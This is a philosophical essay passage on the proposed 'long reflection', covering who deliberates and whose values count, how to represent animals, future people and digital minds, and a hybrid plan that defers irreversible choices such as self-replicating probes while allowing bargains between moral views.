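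A shift in moral views would be more convincing if people who began with different views and reflected in different ways all moved in the same direction, and more so if they kept their new opinions after learning how they had come to hold them. Even then, they could share a human weakness, such as a poor sense of very large numbers. And if their values are under-defined, they may reach different conclusions without anyone having been biased.

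None of the studies lasted long enough to show much about centuries of reflection. The people who were made to reflect on the first boxcar puzzle typically took 98 seconds, and the students discussed meat in class for 50 minutes. A pause of 10,000 years would be about 100 million times as long as that class. During such a pause, people would have time to hear every argument in many different orders, and their children could grow up to disagree with them.

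The philosophers are a partial exception, because many of them had known the boxcar puzzles for years and the order still affected them. But they were answering a questionnaire, and nobody has tested whether the view a philosopher would defend in a book depends on which argument she read first.

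## Who takes part and whose values count

MacAskill imagines the long reflection as ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. They couldn't all address the whole group, because giving each person one minute to speak, one after another, would take about 19,000 years. Somebody would have to decide who gets a hearing, who votes, and when the debate is over.

Critics suspect that people trained in argument would end up with most of that power. They expect this group to be mostly secular, to feel attached to humanity rather than to one place or people, and to count everyone's interests equally. If so, a plan in which the better argument wins would favour those values from the start.

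### What the proposals leave open

In his viatopia essay for Forethought, MacAskill wants better arguments to win out over time, under institutions that nobody can easily overturn. He doesn't specify in the essay who belongs to the deliberating body, how it votes or who can dissolve it. Under such institutions, a mistake about any of these could last a very long time.

Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* suggests learning from how people drew up the United States Constitution, the United Nations and various treaties. These precedents differ greatly in who gets a say. In the UN General Assembly each state has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, counts for as much as India, with 1.4 billion. The American founders let the states decide who could vote, and the states excluded nearly all women.

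Aldred also looked for work on how to combine people's preferences about the far future and found no real discussion. He mentions two possibilities, which are to give each person a small share of the reachable universe to arrange as she likes, or to combine everyone's preferences into one common plan. Dividing space would suit someone who mainly wants to live by her own customs, but it would do very little for someone who wants no one to be tortured anywhere, because she would control one ten-billionth of space and have no say over the rest.

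Who can end the pause matters as much as who can vote during it. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker says that a pause might be wonderful for philosophers with time to read and think, while many other people gave up the gains from new technology. He asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it really could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project. If the people who do the reflecting also decide when they have finished, they have an incentive to prolong a pause that benefits them. An obvious remedy is to let somebody else decide, for example by asking the whole population every thirty years whether to continue.

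### What makes an argument better

Suppose an assembly is discussing whether people may ever take the Moon apart for raw materials. A woman from a farming village objects that her people have timed their festivals by the Moon for as long as anyone remembers. An economist asks what general principle she is relying on, and whether it would also protect a moon that nobody had ever seen. She has no answer ready, so the assembly concludes that her point is weak. She may still be right, but she has never needed to argue in this way, and the economist has practised it for years.

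Debate among strangers also helps impartial views. Strangers tend to look for reasons that any of them could accept. A believer won't persuade many of them by citing a revelation that most reject, and neither will a father who argues that his sick daughter should come first because she is his. Impartial views avoid this difficulty because their premises don't mention anyone in particular.

The father can still win an exemption for his daughter by arguing for a rule that strangers can all accept, one that lets parents put their own children first. A believer can argue for freedom of worship in the same way. But neither can expect the assembly to adopt the reason that motivates them, and they will probably lose where no general rule protects what they care about.

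Philosophers would not necessarily vote for the greatest total happiness. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, cite a survey by Bourget and Chalmers (2014) in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism. Utilitarians would be a smaller share, and total utilitarians smaller still. The survey is old, and it doesn't show that philosophers are representative of anyone else. But it does show that people trained in argument need not be total utilitarians, though critics sometimes treat the two as the same.

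### The people who reflect now

Cremer and Kemp worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk, so they were criticising their own field. They argue that its most influential ideas form a "techno-utopian approach", made up of total utilitarianism, a strong form of longtermism, and transhumanism, the view that exploring enhanced or digital forms of human life is valuable. They think few people hold all three beliefs.

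Their evidence for this is suggestive but limited. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties. That shows only who joined one association almost twenty years ago, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people elsewhere would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They have stronger evidence that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that a few very rich donors provide a large share of its money.

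Cremer and Kemp's most interesting objection is to Ord's order of phases. Ord wrote that if humanity reaches safety "we will have time to think", and they ask who "we" are. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, but the long reflection is supposed to work out what that potential is. Whoever makes humanity safe therefore has to decide part of that question first. Transhumanists think it is dangerous to slow technology down, while other people think it is dangerous to speed it up. Ord himself warns of "desired dystopias", futures that people would wrongly choose, and one of his examples is a world that gives up all further technological progress, so the view of anyone who hopes for such a world is rejected before the reflection begins.

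Cremer and Kemp also doubt that a permanent return to life without farming would necessarily be a catastrophe for people who value virtue, freedom or equality above all. A commenter on *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's post about the paper's reception, found that future abhorrent because almost half of all children would die. This is a good reply because most parents in any culture would agree with it. It suggests that people with different values could agree to rule out more futures than Cremer and Kemp allow, though surely not one of simple farming villages with good doctors.

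They want ordinary citizens to deliberate about risks now, with equal voting power, rather than waiting for a long reflection. One of their reasons is accuracy. They cite work by Hong and Page in which varied groups solved problems better than more uniform groups, even when each member of the varied group was less accurate on her own. This reason applies only if moral questions have right answers. Otherwise, the case for including everyone has to rest on fairness.

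Defenders of existential risk research can reasonably say that some imbalance is harmless in a small research field. People who care most about the far future study existential risk, much as people who love animals become vets, and every moral outlook may be better served if its holders concentrate on what they care about most. This defence fails for a decision about other galaxies, because that decision would bind everyone, including people who had specialised in something else.

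### Whose wishes to extrapolate

The membership problem is older than the phrase "long reflection". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, probably gave the earliest clear statement of it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should first predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. Nobody would have to debate, so speaking time would no longer matter, but the programmers would still have to tell the AI whose wishes to predict.

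Yudkowsky proposed counting the values of everyone alive, with no extra weight for the programmers. He defended this by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were building the machine and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. An outsider could not persuade them to leave Islam out, but she could perhaps persuade them to include the whole world, since they would want an American atheist in their position to do the same. He concluded that if this is the best advice she can give them, she should also follow it herself.

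This justification is about as neutral as one can get, but Yudkowsky didn't claim that the result was neutral. He wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and his starting group leaves out many beings. Chimpanzees would have no say at first, although the majority could admit them later. Infants puzzled him, because a machine that extrapolated only what a six-month-old wants might produce something that never wished to become a human adult. He preferred to let adults' wishes about infants count.

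Yudkowsky also saw that a majority might harm anyone outside it. Suppose that only 20% of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% could pass a rule allowing people to do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating conscious minds and torturing them. Among the voters, only the 20% who minded would be worse off. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but still refused to write in a bill of rights. He guessed that if he drew up ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Before the machine took over, the programmers could still switch it off, by a vote if necessary, or leave that choice to a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome. But none of them could steer a running machine towards a result they preferred.

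Yudkowsky's modesty about his own wisdom is admirable, but the tortured minds would suffer for it. Someone who cares most about severe suffering might gladly accept three mistaken rights if the other seven included a ban on torture. He was not offering a finished plan, and he called the essay obsolete in the text itself. But a long reflection that lets a majority decide everything at the end also has no guaranteed ban on torture.

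### Those who cannot speak

Pigs, people who will be born in 3,000 years, and digital minds that don't exist yet can't speak in an assembly, so others have to speak for them.

Suffering-focused views depend more than most on proxies to speak for those who can't take part. Somebody who cares about freedom of worship belongs to the group she wants to protect, and she can vote. But much of the worst suffering is experienced by beings who will never take part, such as farmed and wild animals, and the digital minds that could suffer in scenarios of vast future suffering (s-risks). Even among humans, a person in constant agony is unlikely to join a debate about population ethics, and people healthy and comfortable enough to do so are badly placed to know what she is going through.

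Cremer and Kemp expect democracies to restrain extreme plans partly because voters won't tolerate disasters that could kill them. This protects voters but not Yudkowsky's tortured minds, because the people who approved the torture were at no risk of suffering it themselves.

Proxies can also have interests of their own. The United States Constitution originally counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when it divided seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Enslaved people couldn't vote, so counting them gave more power to the slaveholding states. Something similar could happen if farm animals counted towards the representation of the districts where farmers kept them.

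**Animals.** Honest trustees may disagree about what animals need. One trustee for wild animals might want to alter species so that fewer of their young starve, while another might want humans to leave nature alone. The animals can't say which trustee serves them better or vote either one out.

**Future people.** A commenter on Cremer's post objected that the paper ignored the difficulty of including future generations in democracy. Which people will exist depends on what the assembly chooses, so the electorate isn't fixed until after the vote. Giving votes to the people who would live in a proposed future doesn't solve this. In Gloor's near-paradise, 99% flourish and 1% live in misery, so the inhabitants might approve of their world by 99 to 1. A suffering-focused critic would need a trustee for the 1% who could block the plan, since a trustee with only 1% of the votes would be outvoted.

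Conscious programs without votes would depend on humans to protect their interests, as pigs do, but giving them votes would let anyone with enough computers manufacture voters. A compromise would be to give them legal protection without votes. Humans would then decide which programs are conscious, and those who profit from the programs' work would have a strong reason to say that none are.

### A thousand seats

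An example with invented numbers shows how much an assembly's choice can depend on its membership rules. An assembly with a thousand seats must choose between two proposals for settling other star systems. Under open settlement, anyone may found a colony and run it as they please. Under guarded settlement, nobody may found a colony unless inspectors can find and help anyone there who is suffering severely. Of the world's ten billion people, four billion favour open settlement and six billion favour guarded settlement.

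The organisers could fill the seats by lot. They could instead choose from the million people with a doctorate in philosophy, economics or space engineering, 65% of whom favour open settlement. Or they could give each side seats in proportion to its numbers. But before they count, a community of one million digital people who all support open settlement makes 5,000 copies of each member, adding five billion people to that side.

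| How the assembly fills its seats | Open settlement | Guarded settlement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | about 400 | about 600 | Guarded |
| By expertise | 650 | 350 | Open |
| By head count after copying | 600 | 400 | Open |

Nobody has heard a new argument or changed their mind. The community that copied itself began as 0.01% of the population, and 2,000 copies of each member would have been enough for a tie.

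Random selection works well here because the majority is large. The chance that most of a random thousand people would favour open settlement is less than one in a billion. But if public opinion were split 49% to 51%, the smaller side would have about a one in four chance of winning most of the seats. For an irreversible choice, the assembly could require a larger majority, or organisers could draw several assemblies and act only if they agreed.

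Reserving assembly seats for trustees of animals and digital minds would change the result only if the trustees held almost a quarter of the seats. This assumes that the trustees all support guarded settlement and that experts hold the other seats in the same proportions as before. A ban on colonies that nobody can inspect would protect the same beings without trustees, but somebody would have to adopt it before the assembly met.

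Banning copies from voting also has problems. Two copies who have lived apart for two hundred years may have different friends, beliefs and children, and it would be harsh to make them share a vote. Even with a ban, a group could gain votes over a long pause by having more children. Suppose a religious community makes up 1% of the world and grows by 1% a year, while everyone else's numbers stay constant. If its children keep the faith, it will make up about 59% of the population after 500 years. So counting everyone equally might favour traditional communities with large families, just as giving experts more say favours people with doctorates.

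Organisers could also give weight to moral views instead of people. In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill described a method for individuals who are unsure which moral view is right. They assign each view a probability, multiply it by how much is at stake on that view, and choose the option with the best total. For example, the fate of other galaxies might have a value of a million under total utilitarianism and 100 under a rival view focused mostly on the present. If total utilitarianism has a 10% probability and its rival 90%, they contribute 100,000 and 90 to the total. Cremer and Kemp object that methods like this tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh other views when large future populations are considered. MacAskill acknowledges the danger that views with enormous stakes will dominate, and also that nobody has settled how to compare stakes between theories. Until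 somebody does, whoever chooses the scale will largely determine which view prevails.

### How far the replies succeed

Advocates of a pause can answer that without one, even fewer people would decide. If a handful of companies and governments settled space, the village woman would have no say about the Moon. Even the assembly of experts would be broader than that group. This reply is strong for decisions such as settling space, which a small group could make for everyone, but weaker for decisions that people now make locally. The woman's village can decide how to hold its festivals, and a world assembly might take that power away.

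Another reply is that assemblies chosen by lot already exist, so there is evidence of how ordinary people would cope. Cremer and Kemp point to citizens' assemblies on climate change, which have recommended new policies across the economy and laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. They also say that people often become more concerned and more ready to act after deliberating. But those recommendations were about how to reach emissions targets, so they don't show that ordinary people can agree on what humanity should aim for. The organisers also choose the speakers and the reading, which can affect the outcome as much as the membership does.

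Finally, anyone can learn to argue. In a rich world with good AI advisers, the village woman could get help putting her case as clearly as the economist puts his, which could remove much of the advantage of training. But people also have to feel free to use their arguments. Cremer writes that some senior scholars tried to stop publication of the paper, mostly for fear of offending the field's funders. MacAskill and several grantmakers replied that they welcomed such criticism and would not hold it against anyone. Both accounts may be accurate, since people can keep quiet for fear of a funder who would never have punished them. Such silence would be more likely if one authority paid everyone who reflected for a living during the pause.

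Organisers could therefore largely address the complaint about trained arguers by filling seats by lot, paying people to attend and giving everyone good advice. Reasons that strangers can share would still have an advantage, so people with religious or local loyalties would do better under rules that let them live in their own way than under a single common plan.

Random sampling does little to answer the complaint on behalf of those who cannot speak. Even a perfectly random sample of humanity would contain no pigs or digital minds. How they fare would depend on how much the people in the sample care about them, or on any protections that someone writes in beforehand. Including or omitting such protections means taking a side on a moral question that the reflection was supposed to leave open.

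## Acting on urgent aims while deferring irreversible choices

A society can pause some choices while acting on others. It could close its factory farms this decade and leave other galaxies alone for a thousand years. The difficulty with such a hybrid plan is deciding which actions can go ahead and what to offer people who still lose from the wait.

### Two questions

Planners could sort proposals by whether people could undo them later without unacceptable sacrifices and whether many different moral views support them.

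- If people could undo it and most views support it, they should go ahead.
- If they could undo it but disagree about it, they can leave it to ordinary politics or let a few places try it first.
- If it is permanent but almost everyone supports it, they should go ahead once they have looked hard for mistakes. Wiping out the malaria parasite is an example.
- If it is permanent and people disagree about it, they should wait.

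They should ask the same questions about doing nothing, because inaction can also have permanent results. Five cases show how the procedure works.

| Proposal | Could people undo it? | Do many views support it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End factory farming | Yes | Mostly | Go ahead |
| Ban the worst uses of digital minds | Yes | Yes | Go ahead early |
| Extend human lives | Only in part | Mostly | Allow treatment, with limits on power |
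| Reshape wild ecosystems | Rarely | No | Small trials only |
| Send self-replicating probes to other stars | No | No | Wait |

Factory farms could reopen within a few years if closing them turned out to be a mistake. Some contractualists, who think of morality as an agreement between people, don't favour closing them because they hold that animals don't matter. But as consumers, these contractualists would lose only some cheap meat. Support from most moral views is enough when those who disagree lose little and can later persuade people to reverse the decision. Pig farmers would lose much more, so a fair plan would compensate them.

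**Digital minds.** A parliament can repeal a ban on torturing conscious programs at any time, but it would have far more trouble dealing with the results of having no ban. If a company had sold a billion copies of a program that suffers, its customers would depend on the copies, and deleting a copy might amount to killing it.

People who can't agree on a complete ban may still agree on a narrower restriction. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a hypothetical company that trains robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. After a long fight with campaigners, the company keeps the method but may use it only when it shows an ethics committee a clear need. That would end most of the suffering, but the committee would have to judge which robots can suffer, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

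Life extension is hard to undo in practice. Anyone can stop taking a drug that slows ageing, but a society in which half the people are over 200 can't give up the drug without letting them die. Brobin also reports that MacAskill counts biological immortality among the ways people could make their values permanent. For example, a dictator who never died would never have to hand power to a successor with different values.

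The best answer is probably to split the proposal. Doctors could treat the diseases of old age, as almost everybody wants, while strict term limits kept rulers and judges from holding office for centuries. Curing the father's daughter also fits the procedure, since it would replace a rare, harmful gene with the version most people already have. The change is permanent, but hardly anyone would ever want the disease back. Her cure could therefore go ahead, like wiping out malaria, while giving children gills would still have to wait.

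Altering a wild species so that fewer of its young starve would be permanent, and people disagree deeply about it. Some of Tomasik's characters are deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Vinding also warns in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* that research often reveals how actions that look helpful could do harm. For example, if rabbits had smaller litters, foxes might starve instead. Biologists could still vaccinate animals, use temporary contraceptives, and try larger changes on a fenced island.

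The case for waiting is clearest for self-replicating probes, because nobody could call them all back once they had multiplied. Each probe would land on a distant planet, build copies of itself from local materials and send them onward. If each made two copies, there would be about a thousand probes after ten generations and about a billion after thirty.

However, a ban on probes might not be enough. *How to Make the Future Better*, one of MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, describes how a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unclaimed resources within the solar system. The leader might gain a billion times the energy Earth receives from the Sun, and could then permanently outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Planners would also have to defer seizures of that size.

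### Making the pause worth accepting

Sorting proposals this way still leaves some people worse off. In the earlier example, a pause was worth accepting only if the loss it caused, C, was less than 40 times r, the chance that people would afterwards follow the person's recommendation. Suppose a doctor cares mainly about patients alive today. For her, C is 30 and r is 0.5, so the pause is worth 40 × 0.5 − 30 = −10, and she should oppose it.

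Organisers could change her answer by paying for relief work during the pause, which would reduce what she loses by waiting. They could also guarantee her more influence over the final decision, for example by giving people who share her view a veto over certain plans.

| What the organisers offer | C | r | Value of the pause to her (40r − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Relief work | 15 | 0.5 | +5 |
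| A guarantee of influence | 30 | 0.8 | +2 |
| Both | 15 | 0.8 | +17 |

Either offer is enough here, but they aren't interchangeable. If C were 50, she would still be at −10 even if she were certain to be heeded, so only relief could win her over. Someone who loses little by waiting but expects to be ignored would gain little from relief, so influence is what matters to her.

The relief also has to replace something the pause takes away. If humanity is deferring a treatment that would have ended her patients' pain, better painkillers reduce C. New schools may be worth building, but they don't reduce C because they don't help those patients.

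A veto helps only if people respect it, and they are least likely to respect it in the worst futures. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* therefore recommends spending some resources in advance to prevent worst-case outcomes. Before any pause begins, people could adopt the ban on colonies that nobody can inspect and build that limit into the ships' engines, where it may still work even if the people on board ignore the ban.

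### When the pause should end

Setting an end date for reflection is another way to limit what is lost by waiting. The forum user who debated Gloor was willing to stop after a few centuries. This makes sense if people do most of their learning early, even if longer reflection would add a little certainty.

Suppose that the first century of reflection is worth 20 to a woman if people then heed her, and each later century adds half as much as the one before. She also loses 4 for every century of waiting. If people are certain to heed her, she should want to stop after three centuries, when the pause is worth 35 − 12 = 23 to her, because a fourth would add only 2.5 and lose her 4. After ten centuries, her total gains and losses would be about equal. If people have only an even chance of heeding her, each century's learning is worth half as much, and she should want to stop after two. People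 with little influence therefore have reason to want a short pause, even if they believe in reflection as much as anyone else.

Different rules can have different review dates. Humanity might review its ban on probes after 300 years but its rules on ecosystems after 30, because animals are suffering in the meantime. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests several kinds of restriction on space, from outright bans on using certain resources to a rule that many countries must approve a project first. Some could be temporary, and others could begin only after a particular event, such as an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

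*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that treaties written now could be worse than ones people could write later with help from superintelligent AI. This is a good reason to let treaties expire, and MacAskill wants more explicitly temporary commitments. It is a weaker reason to have no treaty, since one company could claim most of the solar system before anyone had written a better treaty.

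A fixed end date also has a drawback, because a group with no interest in reflection can build its probes during the ban and launch them as soon as it ends. A staged ending would make this harder. People could first send a few probes that don't copy themselves, under inspection, and allow larger missions only if those went well.

### Bargains between views

People who disagree about morality can also trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a lot about animals, while Paul gives money to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Neither changes the other's mind, but both think the deal makes the world better.

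Opponents can trade as well. Ord imagines two colleagues about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead.

A pause creates opportunities for such deals because people disagree about when things matter. In Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some groups may want goods soon, to help people already alive, while others don't mind when they get theirs. The doctor could give up her claim to a share of distant galaxies, which she hardly values, in return for hospitals now. A total utilitarian would gladly pay for the hospitals to get more galaxies and her support for the pause.

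Setting resources aside for minority views could work similarly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people would be almost fully satisfied by a pleasant civilisation filling the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much space as possible. If the small group takes all the other galaxies within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want. Many views are this easy to satisfy, so reserving a little for each would take almost nothing from the others. It may be wise to make these deals early. A woman without medicine or security will be delighted to get them, but once she is enormously rich, she may want every further galaxy as much as the last.

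Someone who wants no torture anywhere has to bargain over what other people do with their share. If most people are indifferent to digital minds and could treat them well at little expense, a minority that cares could pay the majority to do so.

Tomasik uses an example to show why a bargain can be better than a fight for control. Deep ecologists and animal welfarists each have an even chance of deciding the whole future, and each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each on average. The ecologists care more about variety and large animals than about the number of insects, so the two sides could agree to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. Each side might then get a guaranteed 60.

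If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, Tomasik calculates that a deal would give the welfarists about 34, compared with 20 from fighting, and the ecologists about 88, compared with 80. The calculation uses John Nash's bargaining rule, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The weaker side still gets far less, and Tomasik accepts that bargains reflect power rather than fairness. The wild animals have nothing to offer, so they depend on how much power the welfarists have.

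He also thinks the easiest time to bargain over space is before the first probes leave. The factions could divide up the regions they plan to settle, or agree on one cargo for every probe, so that nobody could gain by grabbing extra territory. Later talks would be very slow. If delegates from the edges of our supercluster of galaxies met in the middle, a round trip for their messages would take about 110 million years. Tomasik also doubts that the machines carrying out a deal would keep the same goals for billions of years, so even an early deal might not last.

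### Where bargains fail

Deals of this kind need more trust than an ordinary purchase. Ord distinguishes two problems. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Ord thinks the second problem is smallest between friends and over short periods, such as a year, but a pause would involve strangers and last for centuries.

Annual instalments would help, because if the total utilitarian pays for the hospitals each year and the doctor's side supports the pause each year, either can stop when the other does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, but contracts that expire would be safer. An unbreakable contract could create the lock-in that a pause is supposed to prevent, and Brobin's summary lists permanent treaties enforced by AI as one route to lock-in.

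Threats are a more serious danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless people who do care hand over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value on views that give extra weight to bad things. People with suffering-focused views would be the easiest to blackmail, so they should want a ban on such threats before a market in moral trades. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system able to enforce a ban.

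In a milder version of the problem, someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord thinks people would stop making offers in any area where this happened often.

Some people won't trade at all. Tomasik notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may give up one sacred thing for another. The father would be insulted by a cheque for his daughter's life, but he might accept a pause that guaranteed her treatment. People who want the same resources for different purposes also have little to exchange. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both want worship to fill the universe but believe in different gods. The doctor and the total utilitarian want very different things, so theirs is one of the easier disputes to settle by trade.

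### Objections to the hybrid plan

The hybrid plan depends on a list of aims that many views support, and critics can say that any such list already contains moral judgements. If people mostly agree about means, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, a list of popular aims will tend to favour people whose goals require health, wealth and technology. A majority could also use the list to ban something a minority values highly.

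Advocates should admit that the list of urgent actions isn't neutral. They can make it fairer by asking how much each action would burden the people who like it least, as well as how many moral views support it. Closing factory farms passes that test much more easily than banning a minority's religious rituals would. People can reverse most actions on the list if those who objected turn out to have been right.

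Hanson's point about small changes adding up applies here. If the farms stayed closed for 200 years, nobody would remember how to run one, and most people would find the idea disgusting. Societies could slow these changes by keeping a few traditional herds and reviewing the combined effect of their decisions every generation. These measures would keep it possible to reopen the farms but couldn't make people want to. It would be odd to force people to keep wanting something they had freely given up, so advocates must either accept some drift or adopt the controls that Hanson fears.

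The plan is hardest on people whose urgent aims require irreversible changes. Someone who thinks that wild animals suffer more than all others combined will watch generations of them starve while biologists study one fenced island. The best response is to set an early review date for ecosystems, spend heavily on the trials, and store seeds and embryos so that more changes become reversible. This person could also press for a deal like Tomasik's as soon as the evidence was good enough. She would still lose something, because later success can't help animals that have already died.

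Finally, protecting one view can disadvantage another. Suppose that the doctor has a rival who also gains 40 if people heed him, and that people always heed exactly one of them. A guarantee that raises her chance of being heeded from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers his from 0.5 to 0.2. If he loses 5 by waiting, the pause's value to him falls from 15 to 3, and he should still accept it. If he loses 10, its value falls from 10 to −2, and he now has the complaint instead of her.

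Organisers should therefore try relief first, because it takes money from her rival without reducing his influence. If someone needs a veto, organisers can limit it to what that person cares about most. Most other people would give up very little under a veto over colonies that permit torture, whereas a veto over all space settlement would let one group keep all of humanity on Earth.
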